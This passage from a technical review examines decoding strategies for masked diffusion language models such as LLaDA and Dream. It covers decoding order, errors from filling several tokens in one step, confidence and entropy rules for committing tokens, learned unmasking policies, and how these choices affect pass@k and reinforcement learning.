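Keeping K candidates takes at least K times as much computation as a single run, so the fair comparisons are with other methods that use extra computation. Voting, which generates several answers and takes the most common one, does slightly better on GSM8K. Left-to-right beam search uses the same scoring but a fixed order, so the difference between it and the full search measures the gain from choosing the order. That gain is 1.4 points on GSM8K, 1.8 on MATH-500, 7.2 on Countdown and 0.1 on HumanEval. With LLaDA-1.5, a version of LLaDA with further training, the gains are 0.9, 3.9, 9.9 and 2.7 points, respectively.

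### Which tasks gain from a free order

Puzzles gain by far the most from the choice of order. In Asano and colleagues' tests, LLaDA and Dream solved no Sudokus when decoding left to right, and Countdown has the largest gap in the search results. In such tasks the constraints run in every direction, and the best place to start differs from one puzzle to the next. The gain also depends on the model. Xu and colleagues solved at least 80% of their Sudokus with the uncertainty rules, but LLaDA and Dream solved only 10 to 21% of the Sudokus in Asano and colleagues' tests with the same kind of rules. Those two models are much larger than Xu and colleagues' and were trained mainly on ordinary text.

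Mathematical working runs from left to right, with each line building on the one before. Asano and colleagues found that the margin rule also chose a nearly left-to-right order on GSM8K. Avoiding random order matters a great deal in mathematics, but the advantage of an adaptive order over left-to-right depends on the set-up. For LLaDA on GSM8K, it was about 10 points in Asano and colleagues' tests. In the search study, low-confidence remasking led by 4.7 points on average but by only 1.3 with 512 positions. When Shen and colleagues drew many samples per problem, left-to-right order did better on both GSM8K and MATH-500. Dream's results are inconsistent. Its left-to-right score on MATH was 33.5%, against 23.0% for top probability, but its left-to-right score on GSM8K was only 18.5%, half its right-to-left score.

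On code, the gains are small and the comparisons conflict. The learned order added 1.5 points on MBPP. In Shen and colleagues' sampling experiment on HumanEval, left-to-right order had the lowest single-sample accuracy, but in their main comparison on the same test it beat low-confidence remasking by 31.7% to 26.8% with 512 positions. HumanEval is small, so that difference amounts to eight functions.

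## Filling several positions in one step

Masked diffusion saves time only when the decoder commits several tokens per step, which also causes the independence error. How much accuracy this loses depends on how many tokens the decoder commits at once. With 256 positions to fill on GSM8K, LLaDA loses half a point of accuracy when it cuts its steps from 256 to about 75, but 12 points when it cuts them to 32.

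### The independence error

Suppose a text has two blanks for the name of a city, and the name is "New York" or "San Diego" with equal probability. A perfect network gives "New" and "San" a probability of 0.5 each at the first blank, and "York" and "Diego" 0.5 each at the second. Both predictions are correct. But the network outputs a separate prediction for each position, so a decoder that samples both blanks in one step draws the two words independently:

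| Name | True probability | Probability in one step |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| San Diego | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| New Diego | 0 | 1/4 |
| San York | 0 | 1/4 |

Half of the names come out mismatched. The usual measure of such a gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂(true probability / sampled probability) over true texts. For both real names the ratio is 2, so the gap is one bit. When the comparison is between a joint distribution and the product of its separate predictions, the divergence is called the total correlation, and it can also be written with entropies:

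> total correlation = (sum of the entropies of the single positions) − (entropy of all the positions together)

Each blank has an entropy of one bit and so does the whole name, which gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

Filling one blank first removes the error but requires a second pass through the network. If the decoder commits "New", the network receives "New □" in the next step and gives "York" a probability of 1.

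Sampling at temperature zero doesn't solve the problem. In the café from the previous section, the most likely first word is "hot" (0.60) and the most likely second word is "coffee" (0.65). A decoder that fills both blanks at once therefore writes "hot coffee", the least popular of the three drinks. It would write a more popular drink if it filled one blank at a time.

Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025) extend the calculation to a whole text in *ParallelBench*. Even with a perfect network, the gap is at least the total correlation among the tokens filled in the same step, given the tokens already visible, summed over all steps. This sum is zero when each step fills one token, and with the best possible grouping it never rises as the number of steps grows. More training cannot reduce this minimum, because it depends only on the texts and on which tokens share a step.

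### Rules for how many tokens to commit

The simplest rule, used by LLaDA's original decoder, commits a fixed number of tokens per step, usually those with the highest confidence. The number stays the same whether all of the predictions are nearly certain or none are.

*Fast-dLLM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed number of tokens per step with a confidence threshold. The decoder commits every position whose most likely token has a probability above the threshold. If no position qualifies, it commits the one with the highest probability. The number of tokens committed per step therefore varies with the text.

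They justify the rule by showing when greedy parallel decoding, which takes the most likely token at several positions at once, gives the same result as greedy decoding one position at a time. Suppose the decoder wants to commit n tokens and the lowest confidence among them is c. Each token is wrong with probability at most 1 − c, so all n are right together with probability at least 1 − n(1 − c), however they depend on one another. Any other combination differs in at least one position, and so has a probability of at most 1 − c. The chosen tokens are therefore the most likely combination if 1 − n(1 − c) > 1 − c, which rearranges to:

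> (n + 1)(1 − c) < 1, or c > n/(n + 1)

In a related result, *STDec* (2026) proves by induction that a sequential decoder picks the same token at each position as a parallel decoder if the tokens' combined error is small enough.

The guarantee requires a confidence above 0.67 for two tokens, 0.80 for four and 0.90 for nine. The confidences in the café example, 0.60 and 0.65, fall just short, and the two ways of decoding disagree there. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, the guarantee covers up to nine tokens, but the threshold rule has no cap and may commit more. The guarantee holds only at temperature zero, and it assumes that the network's predictions come from a single joint distribution, which training does not enforce.

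Fast-dLLM has a second rule that does take the number of tokens into account. This factor rule commits the largest n for which (n + 1)(1 − c) < f, where f is a setting. Kasa, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-dLLM++*, point out that it treats every token as if it were as doubtful as the weakest. Their rule uses all the confidences c₁, …, cₙ and commits the largest set for which

> (c₁ + … + cₙ) − (n − 1) > (1 − lowest confidence) + δ

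where δ is a safety margin. The left side is the lowest possible probability that all n tokens are right together. If the confidences are equal, the rule reduces to the factor rule with f = 1 − δ. On LLaDA it raised speed by up to 37% at comparable accuracy. Kasa and colleagues also prove that no stronger guarantee is possible from the confidences alone.

The entropy-bounded sampler, which Ben-Hamu and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits the independence error more directly. As *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?* describes it, the sampler sorts the positions by confidence and goes down the list for as long as

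> (sum of the entropies) − (largest single entropy) ≤ ε

A group of tokens is at least as uncertain as its most uncertain token, so the left side is never smaller than the group's total correlation. For the city name, the left side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, which is exactly the total correlation. A single token always passes, and tokens that are certain add nothing to the left side.

To compare the rules, take four positions with two possible tokens each, where the more likely tokens have probabilities of 0.998, 0.99, 0.86 and 0.79. The positions' entropies are about 0.01, 0.06, 0.40 and 0.51 nats.

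| Rule | Test | Tokens committed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.9 | 0.86 is too low | 2 |
| Factor, f = 1 | 4 × 0.14 = 0.56 passes, 5 × 0.21 = 1.05 fails | 3 |
| Entropy bound, ε = 0.1 | 0.07 passes, 0.47 fails | 3 |
| All confidences, δ = 0 | 0.638 > 0.21 passes | 4 |

The greedy guarantee ensures only that the chosen tokens are the most likely combination. In the last row, all four tokens may be correct only 64% of the time.

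A decoder can also fill several positions provisionally and then verify them. *Free Draft-and-Verification* (2025) does this, and guarantees the same text as the fixed-number decoder it speeds up.

### What fewer steps cost

*What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?*, a controlled study from October 2026, ran the fine-tuned LLaDA with 256 positions in blocks of 32. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of steps in brackets:

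| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per step | 78.0 (256) | 38.8 (256) | 45.1 (256) | 52.9 (256) |
| Threshold 0.9 | 77.5 (74) | 38.4 (103) | 44.5 (116) | 52.5 (67) |
| Threshold 0.7 | 74.7 (46) | 35.2 (70) | 39.0 (78) | 49.8 (46) |
| Threshold 0.5 | 66.1 (32) | 31.0 (50) | 25.6 (53) | 40.1 (38) |

At a threshold of 0.9, the decoder saves more than half of the steps and loses about half a point or less. Below that, the losses grow quickly, most of all on HumanEval, where one wrong token can break a program. The independence error is probably only part of the reason, because at a low threshold the decoder also commits tokens earlier, before it has the context that might have changed them.

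Wu and colleagues report that their threshold rule made decoding up to 13.3 times faster. They give 4 to 6 times as the usual range on their project page. Their headline figure of 27.6 times combines the rule with an approximate KV cache, on texts of 1,024 positions. All these figures are relative to LLaDA's slow original decoder.

Rules based on confidence slow down unnecessarily when words are uncertain but independent of each other. In a list of 100 city names, each independently "New York" or "San Diego", a decoder could fill all the first words in one step and all the second words in the next without error. But no first word has a probability above 0.5, so the threshold rule commits one first word, then its partner, and repeats this for each name, taking 200 steps for 200 words. The entropy-bounded sampler needs 101 steps because it can commit a second word, which is now certain, together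 with the uncertain first word of another name.

*From Bits to Rounds* (2025) proves that if a model accepts only tokens that pass a confidence test, the number of steps must grow with the information in the text, even if the text's parts are independent and could safely be filled together. Such tokens carry little information (0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9), so each step can add only a limited number of bits.

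### Few steps for fluent text, many for correct text

Whether a small number of steps is enough depends on the measure. Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, compare two:

- Perplexity, or 2 to the power of the average −log₂ p per token. It measures how well the decoder's distribution fits real text, token by token, and is a rough guide to fluency.
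- Sequence error rate, the probability that the decoder produces a text that could not occur in the language at all. One impossible combination anywhere makes the whole text count as wrong.

The result for perplexity is favourable. Feng and colleagues consider n-gram languages, in which each token depends only on the n − 1 tokens before it, and assume a well-trained network. They prove that a number of steps on the order of (n − 1)/εⁿ brings the perplexity close to the best possible, with a gap that shrinks as ε and the network's error decrease. This number does not depend on the length of the text, so doubling the length of a sufficiently long text does not require more steps.

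The analysis of sequence error rate uses hidden Markov models, languages in which an unseen state changes from token to token and determines what can come next. With enough steps and a good enough network, the error rate can be made arbitrarily low. But for one such language, with only 16 symbols, a decoder that takes C·L steps for a text of length L, for some constant C, gets more than half of its texts wrong. The number of steps needed therefore grows at least in proportion to the length. Since each step also takes more computation than a step of autoregressive decoding, the speed advantage disappears.

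The list of city names shows how both results can be true. Suppose the list has m names and the decoder takes N steps, with each blank assigned to a step at random. The two halves of a name share a step with probability 1/N, and half of those names come out mismatched, so each name is wrong with probability 1/(2N). The two measures are then:

> perplexity = √(2 / (1 − 1/(2N)))
>
> share of lists without an error = (1 − 1/(2N))ᵐ

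With 50 steps, one name in a hundred is wrong:

| Names in the list | Perplexity (best possible: 1.414) | Lists without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.421 | 90% |
| 100 | 1.421 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1.421 | 0.004% |

Perplexity is an average per token, so a rare mismatch barely changes it, however long the list is. But each added name lowers the chance that the list has no mismatch. To keep half of the lists free of errors, N has to be about 0.72 times the number of names.

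Feng and colleagues tested this on small models trained on artificial languages, with texts of up to 512 tokens. With about 64 steps, the models nearly matched the perplexity of an autoregressive model and ran 1.57 times as fast. The sequence error rate fell much more slowly as the number of steps increased, and at 2,048 steps it was still above that of the autoregressive model, which made no errors. Filling tokens at randomly chosen steps may explain part of that gap. If 512 tokens are spread at random over 2,048 steps, about one text in five still has two neighbouring tokens filled in the same step.

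They also tried two models of ordinary language. A small masked diffusion model trained on web text matched GPT-2 medium using 32 steps for 1,024 tokens, as measured by the perplexity that a larger GPT-2 assigned to the output. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a 1.1-billion-parameter model fell sharply when it used fewer steps than the answer had tokens (about 30 on average). The web-text result is the weaker evidence because ungrammatical text full of repeated words can get a good perplexity score, as Hoogeboom, Ruhe and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Single Tokens*.

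The negative theorem shows only that hard languages exist, not that English or Python is one of them, and it assumes that chance determines which positions share a step. In the list of names, a decoder that fills all the first words and then all the second words finishes in two steps without errors, however long the list is. In *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers*, Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen (2026) prove more generally that a suitable diffusion model can produce any distribution in as few sequential steps as the best parallel method, if it may also write out intermediate working. The proof doesn't show whether training finds such a model, or whether a confidence rule would correctly choose which positions to fill together.

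### Tasks where tokens depend strongly on one another

Kang and colleagues argue that mathematics and coding tests can hide the damage from parallel decoding. They begin with operations on a list of n different items, for which the total correlation can be calculated exactly. Copying the list or replacing the item at a given position has a total correlation of zero, because the prompt determines every output token. Replacing a randomly chosen item is harder, since exactly one position must change. Shuffling the list is much harder, since every item must appear exactly once.

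For a list of ten items, their formulas give these figures for a perfect model:

| | Total correlation (bits) | Correct when sampled in one step | Correct at two tokens per step, temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, or replace a given item | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Replace a random item | 1.37 | 39% | 50% |
| Shuffle | 11.4 | 0.04% | 25% |

In each row, the one-step accuracy is 2 to the power of minus the total correlation, just as one bit of total correlation made half of the city names wrong. As lists get longer, the total correlation for random replacement levels off at 1.44 bits, or 37% correct. For shuffling it grows without limit, even at two tokens per step. An autoregressive model can do all of these tasks because it conditions each item on the ones it has already written.

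Decoding with a confidence threshold always succeeds at shuffling a list. While two or more items are left, no prediction has a probability above 0.5, so the decoder fills one position at a time. The same rule fails when the task is to replace one random item. In a list of 20, each item has a 0.95 probability of staying, so with a threshold of 0.9 and temperature zero, the decoder fills all 20 positions at once and copies the list unchanged.

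The condition for greedy decoding narrowly fails here, since 21 × 0.05 = 1.05. The factor rule with f = 1 would get the task right in three steps by committing 18 items, then one, then the last, whose content is certain by then. The failure therefore comes from using a threshold that doesn't depend on how many tokens are committed at once, which can make the whole output almost certain to be wrong even when confidence is high at each position.

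To check the calculations, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-1.5 on the tasks and had it fill only the list items. The results matched the calculations. Accuracy on shuffling fell towards zero as lists grew longer. On random replacement at temperature zero, accuracy was 50% with two tokens per step and zero with all tokens in one step. Their full benchmark has more realistic tasks, which are trivial for people and autoregressive models. They report severe losses there too, and conclude that existing rules adapt poorly to task difficulty.

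The number of tokens produced per pass does vary widely in more recent models. Mann, Fhima and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Block Boundaries*, measured it for LLaDA 2.1, a 100-billion-parameter model that can also overwrite its tokens. The model averaged 13.2 tokens per pass on an extended version of HumanEval but only 1.6 on IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions. The researchers also found that progress slows near the end of each block, where the last difficult tokens delay the next block. Letting neighbouring blocks overlap made three models 11.5 to 14.5% faster on average, with little change in accuracy.

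Another approach trains the network so that its separate predictions agree. Hoogeboom and colleagues do this by distillation, training a few-step generator to match a diffusion model's output. The generator still predicts each position separately, but its predictions vary from run to run. It can predict both words of "New York" with near certainty in one run and both words of "San Diego" in another. They report text as good as the original model's or better, in fewer steps. They also note that an older distillation method, SDTT, cannot reproduce two perfectly correlated coin tosses in one step, and that it gains speed by dropping some of the possible outputs. In the city example, that would mean always writing "New York".

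### Learning how many tokens to commit

The October 2026 study trained small networks, called unmasking policies, to choose which tokens to commit. These networks need training examples labelled "commit now" or "wait". Earlier policies took their labels from the finished text. To make the labels, a slow, careful decoder runs on a problem, and a prediction at any step counts as safe to commit if it matches the token that ends up in that position. *LEAP* (2026) defines the largest set of tokens worth committing at a step in the same way.

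A correct token can still be committed too early, because committing it changes the network's input and may change its other predictions. Suppose the careful decoder writes "Total: 48 apples" and commits "48" before "apples". Before it commits either, the network already predicts "apples" but predicts "36" for the number. The token "apples" counts as safe at that step because it matches the finished text. But if the decoder commits it then, the network has to predict the number from "Total: □ apples", an input that never occurred in the careful run, and it may predict a number other than 48.

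The study's alternative label is called trajectory contraction. It treats the careful run, or reference trajectory, as a series of partly filled texts s₀, s₁, …, s_T. For each text sₜ, the procedure looks for the furthest later text that the decoder could reach in a single step:

1. Take a later text sᵤ and list the positions filled between sₜ and sᵤ.
2. Fill those positions with the network's current predictions at sₜ.
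3. If the result is exactly sᵤ, the jump is valid.
4. Label the positions in the longest valid jump "commit now" and all others "wait".

In the example, "apples" gets the label "wait" because the wrong number comes before it in the run. The labels need no extra passes through the network.

The study compared the two kinds of label on 9,169 runs that reached correct answers to mathematics problems. Of the predictions that matched the final output, 28.7% fell outside the longest valid jump, so committing them early would have made the run leave the reference trajectory. Such predictions appeared in 56.0% of the partly filled texts. A run that leaves the trajectory can still reach a correct answer, so these figures measure how permissive the older label is rather than how much harm it does.

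The accuracy of the trained policies is better evidence of harm. On GSM8K with about 31 steps, a policy trained on contraction labels scored 71.9%, compared with 67.2% for one trained on final-output labels. On HumanEval with about 54 steps, the scores were 33.5% and 21.3%. The advantage of contraction labels shrinks with more steps and can reverse. On MATH-500 with 68 steps, the policy trained on final-output labels scored higher, 39.2% to 38.0%, a difference of six problems.

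The finished policy has 856,000 parameters, about 0.01% of LLaDA's size. For each masked position, it takes the network's confidence and internal features and outputs a probability that the position is safe to commit. The decoder commits every position whose probability is above a chosen cut-off, and LLaDA stays unchanged. The policy adds about 1.5 milliseconds per step, so it must cut the number of steps by about 10% before decoding gets faster overall.

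The table compares it with the two main fixed rules at similar numbers of steps. It gives accuracy in percent, with steps in brackets:

| | Learned policy | Confidence threshold | Entropy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.9 (32) | 66.1 (32) | 71.9 (36) |
| | 76.3 (46) | 74.7 (46) | 75.1 (47) |
| | 78.8 (71) | 77.0 (66) | 77.9 (67) |
| HumanEval | 33.5 (55) | 25.6 (53) | 29.3 (49) |
| | 42.1 (99) | 43.3 (105) | 42.7 (105) |
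| | 43.3 (130) | 45.1 (129) | 43.9 (131) |

The policy helps most when steps are few. On GSM8K it reached 77.0% in 42 steps, where the threshold rule needed 66, and it produced 331 tokens a second compared with 232. With more steps, the fixed rules match or beat it. On HumanEval the policy never got above 43.9%, while decoding one token per step gives 45.1%, a difference of only two problems.

Dream showed the same ceiling on GSM8K, where a policy trained for it reached at most 81.7%, compared with 83.1% for one token per step. The policies were trained only on mathematics problems with 256 positions. LLaDA's policy kept most of its advantage on code at that length and on mathematics at other lengths, but it did worse than the fixed rules when both the task and the length were new.

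## Decoding order and the variety of solutions

The comparisons so far mostly score one answer per problem, but a different decoding order may be best when a user can draw many. With one sample per problem, LLaDA solves 40.5% of HumanEval problems under low-confidence remasking and 34.5% when decoding from left to right. With 128 samples per problem, it solves 67.1% at least once under low-confidence remasking and 83.0% when decoding from left to right. Several groups have found this reversal, but they disagree about whether the free order or a detail of the decoder causes it.

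### Pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore draw a larger number n, count the r correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k answers would include a correct one:

> pass@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs do not contain it, so pass@2 is 0.5.

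Two decoders with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. Suppose the first always solves the same half of the problems and none of the others, while the second has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each sample. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight samples per problem, the first still solves 50%, but the second solves 1 − 0.5⁸ ≈ 99.6%.

Repeated sampling is useful only if something can pick out the correct answer, such as the automatic tests in a coding task. Reinforcement learning needs variety for another reason. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each problem, gives each a reward, and computes:

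> advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the correct ones have an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to training.

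Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of training mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already sample. Researchers therefore use pass@k at large k to estimate how far training could take a model. The estimate is rough, especially in mathematics, where a lucky guess at the final number counts as a solution.

### The flexibility trap

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, compared free and left-to-right order on LLaDA Instruct, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream. (They are a different group from Nie and colleagues, who made LLaDA.) Each answer had 256 positions, and the decoder filled one per step at temperature 0.6. For the free order they used low-confidence remasking in blocks of 32. The results for LLaDA Instruct, with random order added, were:

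| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass@1 (%)** | | | | |
| Low-confidence remasking | 78.6 | 30.4 | 40.5 | 40.7 |
| Left-to-right | 78.0 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Random | 43.3 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 15.0 |
| **Pass@128 (%)** | | | | |
| Low-confidence remasking | 97.0 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| Left-to-right | 99.0 | 75.6 | 83.0 | 78.7 |
| Random | 97.5 | 70.6 | 64.9 | 71.8 |

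Low-confidence remasking scores slightly higher on all four tests with one sample but lower on all four with 128, by 12 to 16 points on code and 2 to 4 on mathematics. The other two models show the same general pattern.

Ni and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per problem to check whether free-order decoding solved problems that left-to-right decoding did not. On HumanEval, 35 problems (21.3%) were solved only from left to right, and one (0.6%) only in free order.

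A block of one position forces left-to-right order, and longer blocks give the decoder more freedom over the order. On HumanEval, pass@8, pass@32 and pass@128 all fell as the blocks grew.

### Connectives that the decoder skips

Ni and colleagues attribute the loss to how the two orders treat words such as "Therefore", "Since" and "Let". Earlier work on autoregressive models calls these forking tokens, because the choice of word often determines the direction of the argument. A left-to-right decoder has to choose the word when it reaches that position. A decoder that makes its most confident predictions first skips the position and fills easier ones further on. By the time it returns, the later text has largely determined which word fits.

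Their measurements on MATH-500 fit this account. Connectives were prominent among the tokens that the free order skipped most often. When the model committed to these tokens, their entropy was much lower than in left-to-right order, although the average entropy over all tokens was about the same. Ni and colleagues call this drop entropy degradation.

But lower entropy at the connectives does not necessarily mean fewer solutions. As the café example showed, consistent predictions sampled at temperature 1 give the same variety in any order, because uncertainty missing from one position appears at another. Skipping connectives can reduce variety only if some of that uncertainty is lost, which could happen because the predictions are inconsistent, because a temperature below 1 sharpens them differently in different orders, or because the decoder discards what it samples.

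### JustGRPO

Decoding in any order also makes reinforcement learning harder. GRPO requires the probability of each sampled answer, which for a masked diffusion model is a sum over every order in which the decoder could have filled in the tokens. An answer of N tokens has N! such orders, so earlier methods approximate the sum.

Ni and colleagues avoid the problem with JustGRPO, which treats the diffusion model as autoregressive during this stage of training. To score the tenth token of an answer, for example, it gives the network the prompt and the first nine tokens, masks everything after them, and uses only the prediction for the tenth position. The product of the probabilities assigned to each token is the exact probability of generating the answer from left to right, so ordinary GRPO applies. The network keeps its bidirectional attention and can still decode in any order afterwards.

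JustGRPO raised LLaDA's GSM8K score from 78.6% to 89.1%, and the trained model scored 45.1% on MATH-500. Ni and colleagues also trained LLaDA under the same settings with three methods built for diffusion models. The best of these, SPG, scored 86.9% on GSM8K and 41.8% on MATH-500. On HumanEval, JustGRPO scored 49.4%, compared with 59.1% reported for a method that adds a trainable module to choose which positions to decode.

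Left-to-right training did not harm parallel decoding. On MBPP, the trained model's lead over the original LLaDA grew from 10.6 points at one token per step to 25.5 points at about five. Training takes a lot of compute because each position needs its own pass through the network, but a version that scores only the quarter of positions with the highest entropy reached comparable accuracy in less time.

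Exact probabilities cannot fully explain these results, because a variant that used one fixed random order also had them and reached only 82.2% on GSM8K. Left-to-right order is clearly a good choice for training, but its advantage over a random order gives little evidence about how it compares with a confident-first order.

### What low-confidence remasking throws away

In September 2026, Jeon and colleagues replied that most of the lost variety comes from low-confidence remasking itself, which discards every sampled token except the most probable one. As shown earlier, when m masked positions share a prediction whose top token has probability c, this rule commits a less likely token with probability (1 − c)ᵐ. When c = 0.1 and m = 128, that probability is 0.00014%, compared with 90% under top-probability selection.

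The suppression weakens as the text fills up, because fewer samples compete. Adding up the probabilities for every step of an L-token text gives the expected number of less likely tokens in it:

> (1 − c) + (1 − c)² + … + (1 − c)ᴸ = (1 − c)(1 − (1 − c)ᴸ) / c

For c = 0.1 this never exceeds nine, however long the text. A text of 128 tokens would contain about nine less likely tokens (7%), and about six of them would come in the last ten steps. Top-probability selection would produce about 115 such tokens.

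Raising the temperature hardly helps. Jeon and colleagues use a vocabulary of 20 tokens, in which the top token has probability 0.1 and the other 19 share the rest equally. Even at infinite temperature, where every token is equally likely to be sampled, the chance of committing a token other than the top one in the first step is only 0.95¹²⁸ ≈ 0.14%.

A second example shows how this affects whole solutions. Suppose a problem has ten solutions of 128 tokens each, and the most likely has probability 0.2. No two solutions share a token at any position, so the first committed token determines the entire answer. Top-probability selection produces one of the other nine solutions 80% of the time. Low-confidence remasking does so only if the tokens sampled at all 128 positions come from those nine, which has a probability of about 4 in 10 trillion. If the most likely solution is wrong, drawing more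 samples with low-confidence remasking will almost never produce a different one. Real solutions share many tokens, so the example exaggerates the effect.

The rates of less likely tokens reported earlier for LLaDA on GSM8K at temperature 1.2, 0.7% and 37.6%, came from a single block of 128 positions. With 256 positions in blocks of 32, the rates were 1.1% and 36.2%. Under low-confidence remasking, the committed tokens typically had probabilities above 0.9 at every temperature tested. The less likely tokens were committed mostly at the end of a block, when two or three masks were left.

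Jeon and colleagues then repeated the pass@k comparison on LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5, with 64 samples per problem at temperature 0.6. Low-confidence remasking again scored well below left-to-right order, but top-probability selection came close to it on all four test sets. This is strong evidence against the original explanation, because top-probability selection also fills confident positions first and can postpone connectives too.

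With low-confidence remasking at temperature 0.6, two answers to the same GSM8K problem differed at about half of their positions on average. Most of this variation seems to come from the decoding order. Random sampling affects which position is decoded next, and a different order gives later predictions a different context. Pairs of answers with more dissimilar orders also had more dissimilar texts, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.96 across temperatures and two test sets. Pass@k therefore still rises with more samples, although the decoder mostly varies the order in which it commits to its top choices.

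### Starting at the most uncertain position

Jeon and colleagues also used the freedom to decode in any order to increase variety. Their method, entropy-guided initialization, changes only the first step. The decoder finds the masked position with the highest entropy, samples a token there at temperature 0.9, and then continues with top-probability selection at temperature 0.6.

The new first step raised pass@k above left-to-right order, most clearly on GSM8K and HumanEval. Of the HumanEval problems that LLaDA got wrong at temperature zero, 69.7% were solved within 64 samples using the new first step, compared with 54.5% using left-to-right order. On GSM8K the figures were 94.0% and 93.0%, and the gap was larger at eight samples (80.4% and 74.8%).

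The higher starting temperature does not explain the gain, since it made little difference when applied to the first token of left-to-right decoding. That control does not show whether decoding has to start at the most uncertain position or whether any varied starting point would work as well.

Models trained with reinforcement learning on the method's samples also outscored those trained on left-to-right samples at equal training compute, for all three reinforcement learning methods and on all four test sets. The gains were 2.0 to 3.6 points on GSM8K, 1.4 to 1.8 on MATH-500, 1.2 to 1.8 on HumanEval and 0.6 on MBPP. The HumanEval gains amount to two or three problems, and each score comes from whichever of ten checkpoints did best on the test set, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single figure.

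JustGRPO, one of the three methods, saw its GSM8K score rise from 81.1% to 83.2%. Both figures are well below the 89.1% in *The Flexibility Trap* because Jeon and colleagues trained small add-on weights instead of the whole network. They also kept JustGRPO's left-to-right probabilities while sampling in a different order, and they acknowledge that the probabilities therefore no longer matched the way the decoder had produced the answers.

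### Adding randomness to the order

*A Tale of Two Temperatures* (Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) starts from Ni and colleagues' explanation but concludes that left-to-right order is not the only remedy. In their model, a forking token loses its entropy once the decoder has filled the confident tokens that depend on it, so any rule that sometimes fills the forking token first should preserve variety.

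Their decoder samples a token at each masked position, as low-confidence remasking does, but then chooses the position at random, with the odds depending on the probabilities of the samples:

> P(position i) ∝ (probability of the token sampled at i)^(1/τ)

The setting τ is a position temperature. If two sampled tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the decoder picks the position of the 0.9 token 75% of the time at τ = 1 and 90% of the time at τ = 0.5. As τ approaches zero, the rule becomes low-confidence remasking, and at very high τ the order is random.

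With τ = 1, pass@k for LLaDA and Dream came close to its value under left-to-right order on the four standard tests, except for Dream on HumanEval. This fits both explanations, because the new rule fills forks earlier and also discards fewer unlikely samples. In Jeon and colleagues' 20-token example, τ = 1 would let a less likely token through in about 81% of first steps, instead of 0.00014%.

The method did not close the gap for LLaDA-2-mini and SDAR, both converted from autoregressive models with relatively little diffusion training. Olausson and colleagues suspect that such models perform poorly with any shift towards random decoding order.

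They also softened Fast-dLLM's confidence threshold in a similar way, which let the decoder commit several tokens per step. For a given number of samples, this did slightly worse than left-to-right order, but each sample took much less computation. On MATH-500, LLaDA reached a 70% pass rate after about 4,000 forward passes through the network, compared with about 8,000 when decoding from left to right.

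More variety did not always improve downstream results. When the most common answer was chosen as the final one, the softened threshold's accuracy levelled off below that of left-to-right order, because its answers were more spread out. Scoring the answers with a separate model largely removed this disadvantage. In 72 hours of reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the softened threshold completed about 44,000 training steps, compared with 21,000 for left-to-right sampling, and the resulting models were at least as accurate. But the ordinary threshold often did about as well, so most of that benefit seems to have come from speed.

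### What remains of the flexibility trap

The reply refutes the claim that filling confident positions first is enough to cause the loss. Two earlier papers support the reply. In *Differences in Text Generated by Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used low-confidence remasking to choose a position and then sampled a new token there. The order still favoured confident positions, but the variety of short word sequences returned to about the level of left-to-right decoding.

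The other support comes from Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, who compared several rules on LLaDA at temperature 0.5. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@16, in percent:

| | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence remasking | 34.9 → 46.5 | 41.0 → 57.3 | 48.4 → 64.5 |
| Margin | 28.6 → 59.4 | 35.0 → 61.0 | 45.1 → 71.6 |
| Lowest entropy | 29.4 → 60.6 | 38.7 → 67.0 | 44.4 → 75.1 |
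| Random | 25.1 → 63.0 | 19.6 → 54.9 | 27.9 → 68.5 |
| Lookahead | 36.0 → 70.0 | 38.5 → 69.5 | 46.9 → 77.8 |

The margin and entropy rules also fill easy positions first, but they choose the position before they sample. Both have a lower pass@1 than low-confidence remasking and a higher pass@16 on every test.

The last row is Fang and colleagues' own method. It draws several candidate tokens for a position, runs the network on each resulting text, and favours tokens that leave the remaining predictions more certain. It has the best pass@16 throughout, though the extra runs take more computation. *Exploring More to Solve More* (2026) describes another approach, which guides the sampling towards texts that differ in meaning.

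Fang and colleagues instead explain the lack of variety with a mathematical limit. If a decoder with a vocabulary of 50,000 commits tokens only at positions where the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.95, it has fewer than 2.1 effective choices per token. This limit is too loose to explain the gap, because 2.1 choices at each of 256 positions would still allow more than 10⁸² texts. They also assume in their proof that the decoder commits whatever it samples at the chosen position, but low-confidence remasking does not do this.

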